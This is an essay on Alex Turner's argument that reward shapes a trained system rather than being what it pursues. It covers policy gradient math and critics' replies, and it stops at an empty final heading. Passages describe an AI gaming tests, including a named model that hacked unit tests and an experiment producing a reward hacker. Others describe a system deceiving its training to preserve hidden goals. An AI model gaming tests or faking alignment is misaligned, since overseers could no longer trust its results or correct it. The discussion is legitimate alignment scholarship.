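# Is "reward is not the optimization target" only a point about words?

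## How reward works in training, and what the 2022 essay claimed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores what it did, and an algorithm uses the score, usually called reward, to change how the system will act next time. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and chatbots this way, and they commonly describe the result as an agent that tries to get as much reward as it can. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI have taken that description literally and inferred that a capable enough agent would take control of the reward signal instead of doing the task, a failure known as wireheading.

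In July 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning, published the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He argued that reward shapes a trained system and is not, in general, what the system pursues. Some readers thought this was false. Others accepted it as an account of training but doubted that it contained anything more than a preference for certain words. Their doubt is harder to assess than a flat denial because it accepts his account of how training works, which is where his argument starts.

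### From a number to a changed system

A robot that finds a piece of trash can either put it in the bin or leave it on the floor. The robot's *policy* is its mapping from situations to actions. In present-day systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in what the robot senses and outputs a probability for each available action. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number, the *reward*, to what the robot did, such as 1 for trash in the bin and 0 for anything else. A person pressing a button can also assign the reward. Since a robot makes many moves in a row, training algorithms often add up the rewards over a whole run, or *trajectory*. The total is called the *return*.

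Turner had mainly one family of training methods in view, policy gradients, which make actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter on policy optimization in an online course for newcomers, derives the method from an explicit aim: to maximize the expected return. The derivation finds the small change to the network that would raise expected return fastest. Turner wrote out the result in reply to a commenter on his essay:

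$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R(\tau)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), π for the policy and J for the expected return. Running the policy produces a trajectory τ, with situation s and action a at each step t, and R(τ) is that trajectory's return. The term with the logarithm is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action just taken more probable in that situation. The formula multiplies this term by the return. An algorithm can't average over every possible trajectory, so it runs the policy a number of times, averages over those runs, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. The Stanford notes *Policy Gradients* summarize the effect as a shift in probability toward actions that occurred in high-return trajectories.

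One training step can be calculated by hand. Suppose the network gives each of the robot's two actions a raw score, or *logit*. The softmax rule turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. The learning rate, which scales every step, is 1. The robot samples "put trash in the bin", and the reward function returns 1.

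*Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023), a set of McGill University lecture slides, derives the logarithm term for a softmax policy. For the logit of the sampled action, the term is 1 minus that action's probability, here 0.50. For the logit of the other action, it is minus that action's probability, here −0.50. The reward and the learning rate are both 1, so multiplying by them changes nothing, and the logits become 0.5 and −0.5. The probability of binning the trash is now e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), which is 1.65 / 2.26, or about 0.73.

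A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 0.88, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.27. If the robot had left the trash where it was and received a reward of 0, the policy would not have changed, and the algorithm would have gained no information about the bin. This simple method can only reinforce or discourage actions the robot has tried, though an update may also affect similar actions.

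Most practical versions first subtract a baseline from the reward. In the McGill slides, the baseline is the average of the rewards so far. With a baseline of 0.5, the same successful trip to the bin has a weight of 0.5 and raises the probability only to 0.62. Leaving the trash now has a weight of −0.5, so the reward of zero, which had no effect without the baseline, acts as a penalty. If the designers add 4 to every reward, the baseline rises by 4 too and the updates don't change.

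The robot did not have to perceive the reward at any point in this calculation. The training algorithm, which is outside the network, used the reward to scale its update to the network. In OpenAI's sample code, for example, the policy network takes only observations as input and outputs logits for the actions. A separate function uses the return to weight the log-probabilities of actions already taken. An engineer could delete the reward function after training and the policy would run as before. A designer could also feed the reward into the network, but the method does not require it.

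The same formula can be described in two ways. It is the gradient of expected return, so training does push toward more reward, and an engineer who says that the algorithm maximizes reward is right, at least about what it is designed to do. It is also a rule for reweighting actions, in which reward is one factor in a product. The word "objective" can mean either the quantity that a training process is built to raise or the thing that a trained system pursues, and the formula determines only the first. A commenter called vonnik had said that reward must be what these agents optimize for "by definition". Turner replied that rewarding actions get more weight locally and that nothing in the equation makes the resulting agent aim at reward.

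### The essay's two claims

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his pizza example, a reward optimizer would choose getting the reward without eating the pizza over eating the pizza without getting the reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward or searching for it. Ordinary training may never reveal whether an agent is a reward optimizer. As long as the robot gets its 1 exactly when the trash lands in the bin, a policy that pursues reward behaves the same as one that pursues clean floors. To distinguish them, someone has to test the robot in a situation where it can get the reward without doing the task, or do the task without getting the reward.

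Using that definition, Turner says that reward is not the optimization target "in two senses". Much of the later disagreement comes from readers who responded to only one of them.

One is the empirical claim that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. This could turn out false, and one could test it by training an agent, offering it the choice, and seeing whether it takes the reward. But the claim does not quite match the definition of a reward optimizer, because "intrinsically" is about motive and the definition is about behaviour. A system that grabbed the reward button only as a means to some further end could meet the definition, and it is not obvious whether it would count against Turner. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, raised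 such a case. He remarked that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, and he classed this as power-seeking, not reward-seeking.

Turner's other claim is that reward is the wrong kind of thing to be a utility function, which expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another. A practitioner who gives a reward of 1 for binned trash may think of the number as how much a clean floor is worth. Turner would have the practitioner think of it as part of a reinforcement schedule that builds routines into the network for recognizing trash, approaching it and putting it away. He concedes one prominent exception to his picture of practitioners, reward shaping, in which designers reward intermediate steps they do not value in themselves. A designer who treats reward as utility checks whether the reward function ranks outcomes as the designer would,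 while one who treats it as reinforcement asks how a particular reward at a particular moment will change the system, given what it is currently doing.

Turner says that the choice of training algorithm might matter for the empirical claim, and that there may be an algorithm that produces reward optimizers in the limit. He thinks the choice should not matter for the classificatory claim, as long as the algorithm uses reward to compute local updates. So an experiment that produced an agent that optimizes for reward would refute the empirical claim but, in his view, not the classificatory one. This is why some critics suspected that the classificatory claim had no content.

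### Pizza, buttons and the "cognition-updater"

Turner begins his case for the empirical claim with a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and a process called *credit assignment* makes the thoughts that led to it more likely in similar situations. Most of those thoughts were about the world, such as that the shop is close, that it will be fun to see everyone, or that it is time to take out the wallet. Hardly any were about reward, so hardly any reward-seeking gets reinforced. Turner adds that if the diner had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought and moved the diner slightly toward becoming someone who acts for the sake of reward. He calls this a path to wireheading, so he is not arguing that reward optimizers are impossible.

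The simplest policy gradient method does not work out which actions led to the reward. It gives every action in a trajectory the same weight, relevant or not, and the effects of the irrelevant ones average out only over many runs. A common refinement weights each action by only the rewards that came after it, which helps but is still much less selective than the pizza story suggests.

Turner next proposes replacing the word "reward" with *cognition-updater*, which describes what he thinks the number does. In common English, he says, "reward" has pleasant associations that correspond to nothing in the training process. Suppose a person trains an AI by pressing the cognition-updater button whenever it puts trash in a can. The AI later comes to understand, correctly, that pressing the button triggers an update, and considers pressing it itself. Doing so would reinforce its decision to press,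 so it would press more in future. Turner sees no reason why a system whose history has reinforced dealing with trash would want that. He adds that a sufficiently intelligent system would have a reason not to press the button, since turning itself into a button-presser would stop it from clearing up trash.

The substitution does expose a gap, because "the AI will seek reward" sounds like a truism while "the AI will seek to have its cognition updated" calls for an argument. But a change of name cannot show what a network has learned. The argument depends on the premise that training has so far reinforced thoughts about trash and not thoughts about the button, which is a conjecture about what goes on inside a particular network. Turner is fairly open about this, and says he is not certain his model is right. In a footnote, he rests the idea that reward reinforces existing thoughts on a further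 supposition, that updates run more easily along concepts a network already has. To the objection that an early agent might think "putting trash away will lead to reward" and have that thought reinforced, he replies by asking why, if the room happens to have blue walls, we shouldn't also expect an agent that cares about blue walls. This reply shifts the burden of proof, but it would be much weaker for a system that had already read a great deal about reward and very little about the walls. Turner notes that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had not tried to analyze.

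Turner does describe a setting in which reward must become the target. Convergence theorems give conditions under which a learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best possible policy for a reward function. In value iteration, for instance, the algorithm keeps a table of estimated values for every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If taking drugs on the far side of the world carries a huge reward, then after enough rounds an agent following the table will travel there. Turner argues that people do not work like this and that real AI systems will not either. The theorems assume thorough exploration, and an agent that tried everything at least once would soon kill itself. An agent that never tries the drugs, or the button, receives no update toward them, just as the robot that left the trash on the floor got no information about the bin.

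Turner also rejects the inference that because training selects for high reward, it will tend to produce agents that pursue reward. He gives evolution as a counterexample. But he grants that some people care about pleasure for its own sake, and he expects generally intelligent agents to have secondary, weaker values around reward.

### What Turner wanted alignment researchers to change

The dispute over wording matters because Turner drew several conclusions from it for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. He holds that any argument that assumes trained agents optimize reward is suspect until someone supports it another way. He also holds that wireheading was never a high-probability problem for agents trained by reinforcement, unless there is a specific explanation of how thoughts of acquiring reward would become central to their decisions.

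Turner's most far-reaching recommendation is that researchers stop worrying about finding an "outer objective", a reward function so well designed that a powerful agent could safely maximize it. He argues that they won't get an agent that maximizes the specified function in the first place. He wants them to ask instead how to grow good cognition inside the trained agent. He also asks researchers to model agents as carrying out behaviour that past reinforcement built up. He still finds it useful to think about which policies score highest in training, mainly as a way to generate possible failures whose mechanism someone can then check.

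Most of this advice depends on the empirical claim. If trained agents did tend to become reward optimizers, finding a reward function that is safe to maximize would be urgent, whatever kind of thing reward is. The classificatory claim adds the habit of looking at what each update does instead of what the reward function would rank highest.

### The two corrections

Turner originally wrote in the essay that in policy gradient methods reward reinforces "antecedent computations", meaning whatever the network was computing just before the reward arrived. On 15 November 2022 he added a note saying that this is not true in general. The gradient points toward the parameter change that most efficiently raises the probability of the sampled action, and that change may build or connect something new instead of strengthening the computation that produced the action. In the revised text, he describes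 reward as giving more weight to certain kinds of actions in certain kinds of situations, and so chiselling "cognitive grooves" into the agent.

The correction weakened Turner's claim from something close to an impossibility argument to a judgement about how likely reward optimizers are. In a comment, he reproduced one of the sentences he had replaced. It said that agents which do not think about reward before getting reward *will not* become reward optimizers, because credit assignment would find no reward-oriented computations to reinforce. In the new passage, he allows that training could combine a prediction that pizza will be rewarding with the motor routine for taking out a wallet, creating a new motive, but he says only that this is one possible direction among others.

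A second note, dated 18 September 2023, limits the essay's scope to the *model-free* policy gradient setting, in which a system learns actions directly from reward. The two algorithms named are REINFORCE, the plain method worked through above, and PPO, a popular refinement. This leaves out *model-based* systems, which plan with a learned model that predicts outcomes and reward. In such a system, predicted reward can be part of the decision procedure itself, so the remark that a policy need not take reward as an input is little reassurance. The note is in tension with the body of the essay, where Turner still says that he has considered a few model-based set-ups and thinks the key lessons carry over. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum user soon asked for proofs or experiments that would settle which algorithms do treat reward as a target, after the writer gwern had argued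 to Turner that a broad range of them do.

### Three ways to agree and shrug

Critics who accepted the essay's account of how reward works in training, but denied that much followed from it, gave three replies. The first is that competent people already knew all this, which chiefly challenges the novelty of the empirical claim. Chris van Merwijk commented under the essay that its basic point was already in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper he had co-written on how a trained system's goal can differ from what its training selected for. The second is that calling reward an objective or a goal is a harmless shorthand that experts can explain when asked, which challenges the classificatory claim and the need to police anyone's wording. The third is that once both sides agree on how reward changes a policy, saying that reward "is not an objective" doesn't change any prediction about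 what the policy will do, so the classificatory claim can't be right or wrong.

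## The reply that practitioners already understood this

Chris van Merwijk thought that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper he wrote with Evan Hubinger and three other researchers, had anticipated Turner. The paper is about what can happen when training produces a system that does some optimizing of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the training algorithm the *base optimizer* and the quantity it optimizes the *base objective*. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is reward. If the trained network itself searches through possible plans, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and whatever it searches for is its *mesa-objective*, which can differ from the base objective.

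One of their examples is close to Turner's trash robot. Engineers train a robot to clean a room, but it learns to pursue dust in its vacuum cleaner rather than a clean room or reward. During training the easiest way to collect dust is to clean the floor, so the robot scores well and nobody notices a problem. In a room with a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil.

Hubinger, the paper's lead author, told Turner that the paper was "extremely explicit" that nobody knew how to get an agent that actually optimizes a specified reward function. He granted that many alignment researchers used to make the mistake Turner described, but thought that by 2022 most serious ones understood the distinction. He liked the essay and was glad to see the idea explained in a new way, and objected only to Turner's claim that few people had grasped it.

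### The argument from deception

Van Merwijk's best evidence is the paper's account of deception. Suppose the dust-collecting robot becomes capable enough to work out that it is in training, that the algorithm will change it if it scores badly, and that training will eventually stop. It then has a reason to clean the floor properly, because doing so preserves its goal until it can pursue that goal freely. This strategy works only if the algorithm responds to the system's behavior and cannot detect its goal. If high reward automatically made a system value reward, each successful deception would weaken the goal it was meant to protect. Van Merwijk asked how anyone could follow this story without seeing the base optimizer as something that reinforces whatever computations came before the reward. He said the paper's talk of an optimizer that "tries" to achieve an objective and "fails" was a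 metaphor, and that its authors all knew what it stood for.

This is good evidence of what the authors believed but weaker evidence of what their readers learned, and van Merwijk did not claim that the paper had communicated the point well. Turner skimmed the paper again and found that it consistently described reward functions as objectives. One passage he quoted describes a gap between "the reward for which the system was trained" and the reward that an observer could reconstruct through inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for a reward function that would explain the system's behaviour. As van Merwijk said, the passage separates what trained the system from what the system appears to pursue. But it also describes what the system appears to pursue as another reward function, and Turner wanted to break that habit.

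Turner also complained that most of the paper's arguments, as he remembered them, were about selection, meaning which kinds of system would score highly and therefore survive training. He wanted people to ask which computations a particular update strengthens. The deception argument can be made in terms of either selection or updates. A deceptive system scores as well as an honest one, so a process that filters systems by score will keep both, and a reader can follow that version without any view about what an update does inside a network. Oliver Daniels, in a 2025 forum discussion, thought that the usual version does depend on what updates do. In that version, a network starts out doing random things, happens to behave well as a means to some other end, and training reinforces the circuits that produced the behaviour. I don't think accepting the deception argument proves that a reader had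 this second version in mind.

It is also odd to credit the 2019 paper with the idea that training reinforces "antecedent computations", the phrase van Merwijk used, because Turner withdrew that phrase as a general description in his correction of November 2022. If the paper contained the idea in that form, it contained the same error. The paper and the corrected essay share the weaker idea that an update depends on how the system behaves and currently works, and does not copy the reward function into the system as a goal.

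### Plainer statements from 2019 and 2020

Other writers had come closer to Turner's wording. Vladimir Mikulik, another co-author of the 2019 paper, published an informal companion to it that year called *Utility ≠ Reward*. He distinguished an agent's reward signal from its utility function and wrote that a policy does not, in general, optimize for its reward. Even the title is close to Turner's classificatory claim. Turner later reread the essay and said he was pleasantly surprised by its treatment, including its hedges. He became more confident that at least some thinkers had understood these points, although he added that other things had made him less confident.

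Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in section 18 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents. He distinguished the system that does the training from the agent it produces. He described rewards as signals that guide training, and considered it a mistake to assume that the agent values them.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, quoted his own *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) to Turner. He had written there that the objective function is a powerful tool because "samples drawn from it shape that agent's motivations and cognition", not because it defines those motivations. He concluded that researchers should worry less about the extreme optima of an objective function, which will not come up during training, and more about how the function and the rest of the training set-up push agents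 toward thinking in desirable ways. This is very close to Turner's advice to stop looking for a reward function that is safe to maximize. Turner agreed with the passage but suspected it was too mild to correct the mistakes he saw around him.

Turner later divided the essay into three claims: that reward is not by definition the optimization target, that reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings, and that trained systems won't primarily optimize the reward signal. Mikulik, Drexler, Ngo, and Hubinger and his co-authors had all made the first claim or one that implies it. Mikulik and Drexler had also made most of the second. The third is a prediction that goes further than the passages his critics cited, since someone can write that nobody knows how to produce an agent that optimizes a given reward function without predicting that such agents will fail to appear.

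Turner did not defend the originality of all three. He asked van Merwijk for examples of others plainly spelling out which computations get reinforced when credit assignment runs. He said he would move toward thinking that his points were old ones in different terms if he saw several comments from before the essay, by people he had not influenced, that clearly explained how reward "chisels" computation into a network. He could remember one along those lines, written a few years earlier by the forum contributor Wei Dai.

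### Quotations from the field

The alignment researchers who wrote these texts were a small group, and Turner thought that the wider field of reinforcement learning was confused. In an appendix to the essay, he collected sentences from prominent works on the subject that describe reward as the agent's goal. In one, from a 1996 survey, Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore give the agent the "job" of finding a policy that earns as much reinforcement as possible, by some long-term measure. Turner did not dismiss such sentences as loose phrasing. He said that he had written a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and had still believed what they seem to mean.

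Daniel Filan, also an alignment researcher, answered that the quotations are correct on their plain reading. In the sentence from the survey, for example, the "agent" finds a policy, so the word must cover the learning algorithm and not only the trained network. The agent's "job" is the task its designers set. Read this way, the sentence is an ordinary description of what policy gradient methods are for. It is doubtful only if "agent" means the trained network and "job" means what that network pursues.

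I think Filan is right about that sentence, and his answer limits what the appendix can prove. The quotations show that the field writes about reward in words that fit both the correct view and the mistaken one, so they can't establish which view the writers held. Turner's remark about his own doctorate is better evidence because it reports what he believed, although it is only one person's memory.

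### The "Reward is Enough" episode

Turner also argued from what people in the field had not written. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all prominent in reinforcement learning, published *Reward is Enough*. They hypothesized that maximizing reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows most if not all of the abilities studied as part of intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. They held that researchers do not need to formulate a separate problem for each ability, and that powerful learning agents with simple rewards in a rich environment could develop general intelligence.

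Ngo had told Turner that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed, including in mainstream reinforcement learning. Turner replied that if professionals understood his point, some of them would have raised it against this paper. He had searched for fifteen minutes and found nobody who had raised it. He wrote that the paper's thesis was badly wrong and its authors were famous, yet no one had pointed out the obvious error. He concluded that "RL researchers don't get it" and asked whether Ngo knew of anyone outside alignment who had made the essay's points.

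Ngo replied by quoting the paper's summary and asking which claim in it Turner rejected. He thought the summary was consistent with Turner's position, since reward can be enough to drive intelligent behaviour whether or not the trained system aims at reward. He compared this to evolution. It is an important insight that humans do not pursue genetic fitness, but that is no reason to say that biologists who describe evolution as optimizing for fitness have missed that insight. To avoid confusion, Ngo spoke of the algorithm's optimization target or the policy's, and never of the "RL agent's". He disliked the title of Turner's essay because it implies that there is only one target.

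Turner reread the paper and said he had misunderstood part of it, in a way he had not easily noticed even while rereading. He now considered it much less egregious. He accepted that he was not trying hard enough to read existing work favourably, and provisionally retracted his comment while he prepared a fuller response. But he kept his general conclusion. He still disagreed with parts of the paper, and still thought that Sutton and his co-authors had missed the key points and that Ngo underestimated how many other people had missed them.

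The retraction undermined most of the argument from silence, because people's failure to object to a mistake isn't informative if the paper doesn't contain it. A fifteen-minute search was weak evidence anyway. The episode also gives some reason to doubt Turner's other attributions, since he was looking for a particular confusion and found it in a text that didn't imply it. But Ngo's reading doesn't show that reinforcement learning researchers do understand the distinction, because the summary is compatible with both views and so isn't evidence for either.

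### What counts as knowing it

In the comment he retracted, Turner noted that he and Ngo might mean different things by "getting it". He took Ngo to mean that people get it if, when pressed, they "will admit reward is not the optimization target". Turner's own standard was "not consistently emitting statements which contravene the points of this post". He thought it unlikely that most alignment researchers understood the essay but kept making statements that suggested otherwise.

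Both standards have a weakness. The first is too easy to meet, because asking a researcher "is reward what the trained policy is optimizing for?" gives away most of the answer. The question contains the distinction that the researcher may never draw unprompted. Turner's standard requires someone to judge whether a statement contradicts the essay, and that depends on what the statement's words mean. A person who calls reward an "objective" contradicts Turner on only one of that word's two meanings. Van Merwijk meant the quantity that training raises, and he regarded the disagreement about the word as terminological. Someone who applied Turner's standard strictly would count him as not getting it, even though he explicitly explained how the updates work.

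A more informative test would be to ask for a prediction about a particular training run, without mentioning the distinction, and see whether the answer relies on the mistake. In the one such case Turner reported, he privately asked a senior researcher what a specific training scenario would produce, and the researcher explicitly made the mistake and later acknowledged it. Another respected researcher seemed to make the same mistake some time after discussing the essay with him. These cases are better evidence than the appendix because they involve inferences, not only phrasing. But Turner did not name the researchers or describe the scenario, so no one else can check whether the answers were mistaken. He also said that he was explaining the essay's points to people every week, regardless of what anyone had published before it.

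Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, also often found himself explaining to people that reward may not be the optimization target. He thought the point "mostly hasn't propagated into some parts of their other reasoning about alignment", not that they literally failed to understand it. Such people would satisfy Ngo's standard and still draw bad conclusions when thinking about something else. Turner similarly guessed that alignment theorists would answer correctly when pressed, and implicitly use the right picture when they trained models, but leave it out of their day-to-day theorizing. Shah was not yet persuaded that it was wrong to call reward a base objective, though he thought he might agree once he understood what Turner meant.

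Shah's account fits the evidence better than either of the simpler accounts. It explains why Hubinger found that serious researchers understood the distinction while Turner kept meeting people who reasoned as though they did not. It also fits van Merwijk's experience, which only partly supports his own side. He said that he had been correcting people about wireheading for some time, mostly away from the forum. He had expected them to see the point after reading *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but many had not.

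In a later review of Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi wrote that he had first learned of the problem from the 2019 paper and popular accounts of it, and could repeat terms such as "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer" without really understanding them. He understood the idea some months later, when he read Turner. He answered the objection that nobody makes the mistakes the essay describes by saying that some people do, and that he had. He thinks some people assume that reward is the optimization target by definition or by design, when this claim needs an argument. One public example is the commenter vonnik, who had told Turner that reward was the target "by definition".

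Järviniemi withdrew the review and then reinstated it. He explained that he had felt insecure about not knowing the details of the algorithms people use, and had deferred to others who disagreed with Turner on related topics. He later decided it was still worth saying that reward-seeking is not true by definition. He wished he had been clearer that it may still be very likely, and gave the example of Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model that hacked the unit tests for its code. His testimony supports the claim that people made a conceptual mistake, but it does not establish how often trained systems will pursue reward.

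Van Merwijk had a general explanation for histories like this one. One person explains an idea. A second person doesn't get it from the explanation, works it out, and writes a new version that seems to contain an insight the old one lacked. A third person then doesn't get it from the new version. Van Merwijk thought Turner was the second person, and pointed out that Turner's explanation did not always work either, since Turner himself complained that people kept making the mistake after he had explained it. This account seems to fit Järviniemi's case too, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone already understood. If each explanation works for only some readers, a correct statement in a 2019 paper is weak evidence of what its readers believed in 2022.

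### The argument resumes in 2025

Three years later, Turner again claimed originality. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment in which Ariana Azarbal trained a language model on solutions to coding problems. She produced the solutions with a prompt that encouraged cheating, kept only the honest ones, and removed the prompt before training. The model then cheated more often than before, apparently because the reasoning in its training examples focused on passing the tests. Turner counted this as a success for the idea that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. As best he could tell, people before his essay had mostly thought of reinforcement learning as a sieve or "a carrot and stick", and few besides him and Quintin Pope had suggested that what a system learns depends on why it took an action. He named the researcher Steve Byrnes as a possible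 exception.

Daniels said that this confused him, because people had widely discussed goal misgeneralization (a system that performs well in training and pursues the wrong goal elsewhere) and deceptive systems before 2022, and those discussions were all about policies that got high reward for the wrong reasons. Another commenter objected to his choice of verb. A reply quotes Daniels as having written that the policies were "maximizing reward", but his comment now reads "receiving high reward". So Daniels had used wording that blurs the distinction while arguing that it was common knowledge. Changing the wording did not affect his argument, which suggests that the slip had not misled him, though by Turner's standard it would still have counted against him.

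Other participants discussed how much credit Turner and Pope deserved. One thought that the good parts of shard theory, their research programme, amounted to explaining policy gradients to the safety community, but that this "needed explaining" and so deserved credit. Daniels doubted that the community had needed the explanation. He was willing to credit them with drawing attention to the prospect of shaping a system's goals through careful choice of rewards, which he agreed others had neglected. Someone else argued that many people would have given the right answer a reasonable probability if Turner had described Azarbal's experiment to them beforehand. This participant thought that coming up with the experiment was harder, and that the essay's way of looking at reward had helped with that.

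One commenter made the most useful suggestion, which was that the essay represents "a bundle of ideas" that differ a good deal from what LessWrong readers usually assume when taken together, but not individually. In the commenter's example, a person can accept that reinforcement learning works like conditioning an animal and also believe that enough of it will eventually select for an agent that maximizes expected utility. The first idea is familiar and belongs to Turner's bundle, but he rejects the second. A reader who recognizes the first may reasonably find nothing new in the essay, while Turner may reasonably think that the reader has not taken it in.

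### The missing survey

The evidence consists of quotations, private conversations and the recollections of people already taking part in the argument. It doesn't establish how many practitioners hold the mistaken view, or held it in 2022, and no one seems to have surveyed them about it.

More recent wording is also ambiguous. The blog post *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) contains the sentence "The policy is maximizing reward, as we are training it to do", which attributes the maximizing to the policy and presents it as the expected result of training. Turner would presumably count this sentence against its author. But in the same passage the author describes the desired behaviour as only "metastable" in the reward landscape, meaning roughly that training could push the system out of it. That description concerns how updates change a policy, so the author could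 hold either view of what the policy pursues.

Ngo made a prediction that a survey could test. He expected reinforcement learning researchers to give broadly sensible answers if asked separately about the algorithm's target and the policy's target, provided that they accepted that a policy can have a target at all. Their answers would measure understanding by his standard. To find out whether Shah is right, the survey would also need a question that does not reveal the distinction, such as what Turner's trash-clearing robot will do when it can reach the reward button. The respondents' reasons would matter more than their answers. Someone might expect the robot to press the button because it was rewarded for pressing it by accident during training, which would be no mistake on Turner's account. Someone who expected it to press the button because such robots maximize reward would be making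 the inference Turner attacked.

### What follows if the critics are right

If the survey showed, as Hubinger would expect, that nearly every competent researcher had understood the distinction since 2019, Turner would have been wrong about his audience. His advice to treat every argument that assumes reward optimization as suspect would also lose much of its justification, since the people who made those arguments might have meant something defensible. Ngo pressed him on this point, asking whether the essay implied any specific disagreement with the risk scenario that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had recently published.

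But the claim could be old and still have content. Hubinger said that many alignment researchers used to make the mistake it corrects, and Ngo said that he had made it too. They could not have made that mistake if the claim had no content. A critic who says that the point was well established by 2019 therefore can't also say that it is empty. Van Merwijk avoids this contradiction by criticizing two parts of the essay separately. He says that its account of how reward changes a system was already known, and that its refusal to call reward an objective is a matter of terminology. The second criticism needs a separate argument.

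Practitioners can also know the essay's core claim without accepting the rest. Ngo said he was aware of the claim but disagreed with most of the essay. He thought improving reward functions is in practice one of the few good ways to move a system toward the kind of thinking its designers want, so calling everything a problem of inner cognition was an overcorrection. Turner answered that he had relatively little idea which changes to a reward function would improve the cognition that training produces.

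## The reply that goal language is harmless shorthand

Van Merwijk regarded Turner's objection to the word "objective" as a matter of terminology, and other readers took a similar view. They read "the agent maximizes reward" as shorthand for a longer, true sentence that anyone competent in the field can supply. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* compared it to saying that a language model minimizes cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the word that comes next. People who say this don't mean that the model reasons about cross-entropy, since training has left it with heuristics that predict well. The commenter thought that systems trained by model-free reinforcement learning maximize reward in the same sense.

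### The algorithm's target and the policy's

Ngo's terminology, which gives the algorithm and the policy separate optimization targets, is the most careful version of this defence. For the trash robot, the algorithm's target is expected return, by design. The policy's target is whatever the trained network steers toward, which could be clean floors, a full bin or reward. The policy may have no target if the network is only a set of habits. Someone has to study or test the network to find out.

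In these terms, Turner's title could mean that reward is not the algorithm's optimization target or that it is not the policy's. The first claim is false of policy gradient methods, at least in the ordinary sense of what they are designed to raise. The second is a prediction about trained networks and may well be true. Ngo used a comparison with evolution to accuse Turner of moving from the claim about policies to the claim about algorithms. This is a little unfair, because Turner based the classificatory claim on what reward does in an update, not on what trained agents want. But a reader of the title alone could not tell which claim he was making.

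The comparison with biology is a good defence of goal language as shorthand. Biologists can say that evolution optimizes for fitness, and use the idea to explain why mothers care for their young, without supposing that mothers want to spread their genes. The comparison is less useful for predicting how often a policy's target will match the algorithm's. According to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, evolution keeps changing which traits it favours, and fitness measures only how strongly it favours them. Engineers who train an image classifier apply the same criterion throughout, so the analogy, as far as it holds, suggests that AI systems should be more likely than animals to do what they were selected for. That still doesn't settle whether the trash robot will pursue binned trash or reward, because the two coincided throughout its training.

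### Dawkins's condition

Biologists have argued about this kind of shorthand for much longer than AI researchers have. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins wrote as though genes had aims, on the condition that he could always translate the loose talk back into strict terms. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. Dawkins replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) by translating his loose talk into strict terms.

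In his usage, behaviour is "selfish" if it raises the actor's chances of survival and lowers another's, and "altruistic" if it does the opposite, regardless of feelings. An oak tree would count as altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so shaded the saplings around it less. He explained maternal care in the same way, without mentioning what any gene wants. Genes that make mothers look after their infants tend to survive in those infants' bodies, while genes that make mothers neglect them tend to die with the infants, so the genes for care spread.

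Dawkins also said that the phrase "a gene for" some characteristic is always shorthand. In a normal environment, a gene for brown eyes accounts for the difference in eye colour between individuals who have it and those who have an alternative gene at the same place on the chromosome. It does not make brown pigment by itself. This longer description allows for something the shorthand seems to rule out. There could be a single gene for reading, complicated as reading is, if the alternative gene caused a brain lesion that prevented people from learning to read. The longer description also implies that "the gene for brown eyes" would mean nothing if everyone had the same gene and the same eye colour.

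So a shorthand meets Dawkins's standard if it has a strict version and its users draw only the conclusions that the strict version supports. "The algorithm maximizes reward" easily meets this standard, because its strict version is the policy gradient formula and nobody concludes from the shorthand that the formula has desires.

"The agent maximizes reward" is harder to defend, for a reason Dawkins gave. He had thought he was safe from misunderstanding because no sensible case can be made that genes have emotions. If he had written about a selfish elephant, he said, he would have had to state "over and over again" which sense he meant, because elephants may well have feelings like human selfishness. A trained AI system is like the elephant because it might really pursue reward. Whether it does is part of the dispute, so a reader has no reason to reject the literal interpretation.

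Dawkins's precautions did not always prevent misunderstanding, even about genes. In ProSocial World's *Why Is Everyone Still So Muddled About Selfish Genes* (2012), a speaker who toured England reports that people used "selfish genes" to mean selfishness in the everyday sense, although Dawkins and others had been explaining since 1976 that selfish genes need not produce selfish individuals. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins* attributes a similar confusion to Midgley, who drew conclusions about organisms from a claim about their genes. Dawkins thought that most lay readers of his book had understood him, and one speaker's tour is weak evidence against that. But his condition requires only that the writer be able to translate the shorthand, so a writer can meet it even if many readers misunderstand.

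### Moving the goal somewhere else

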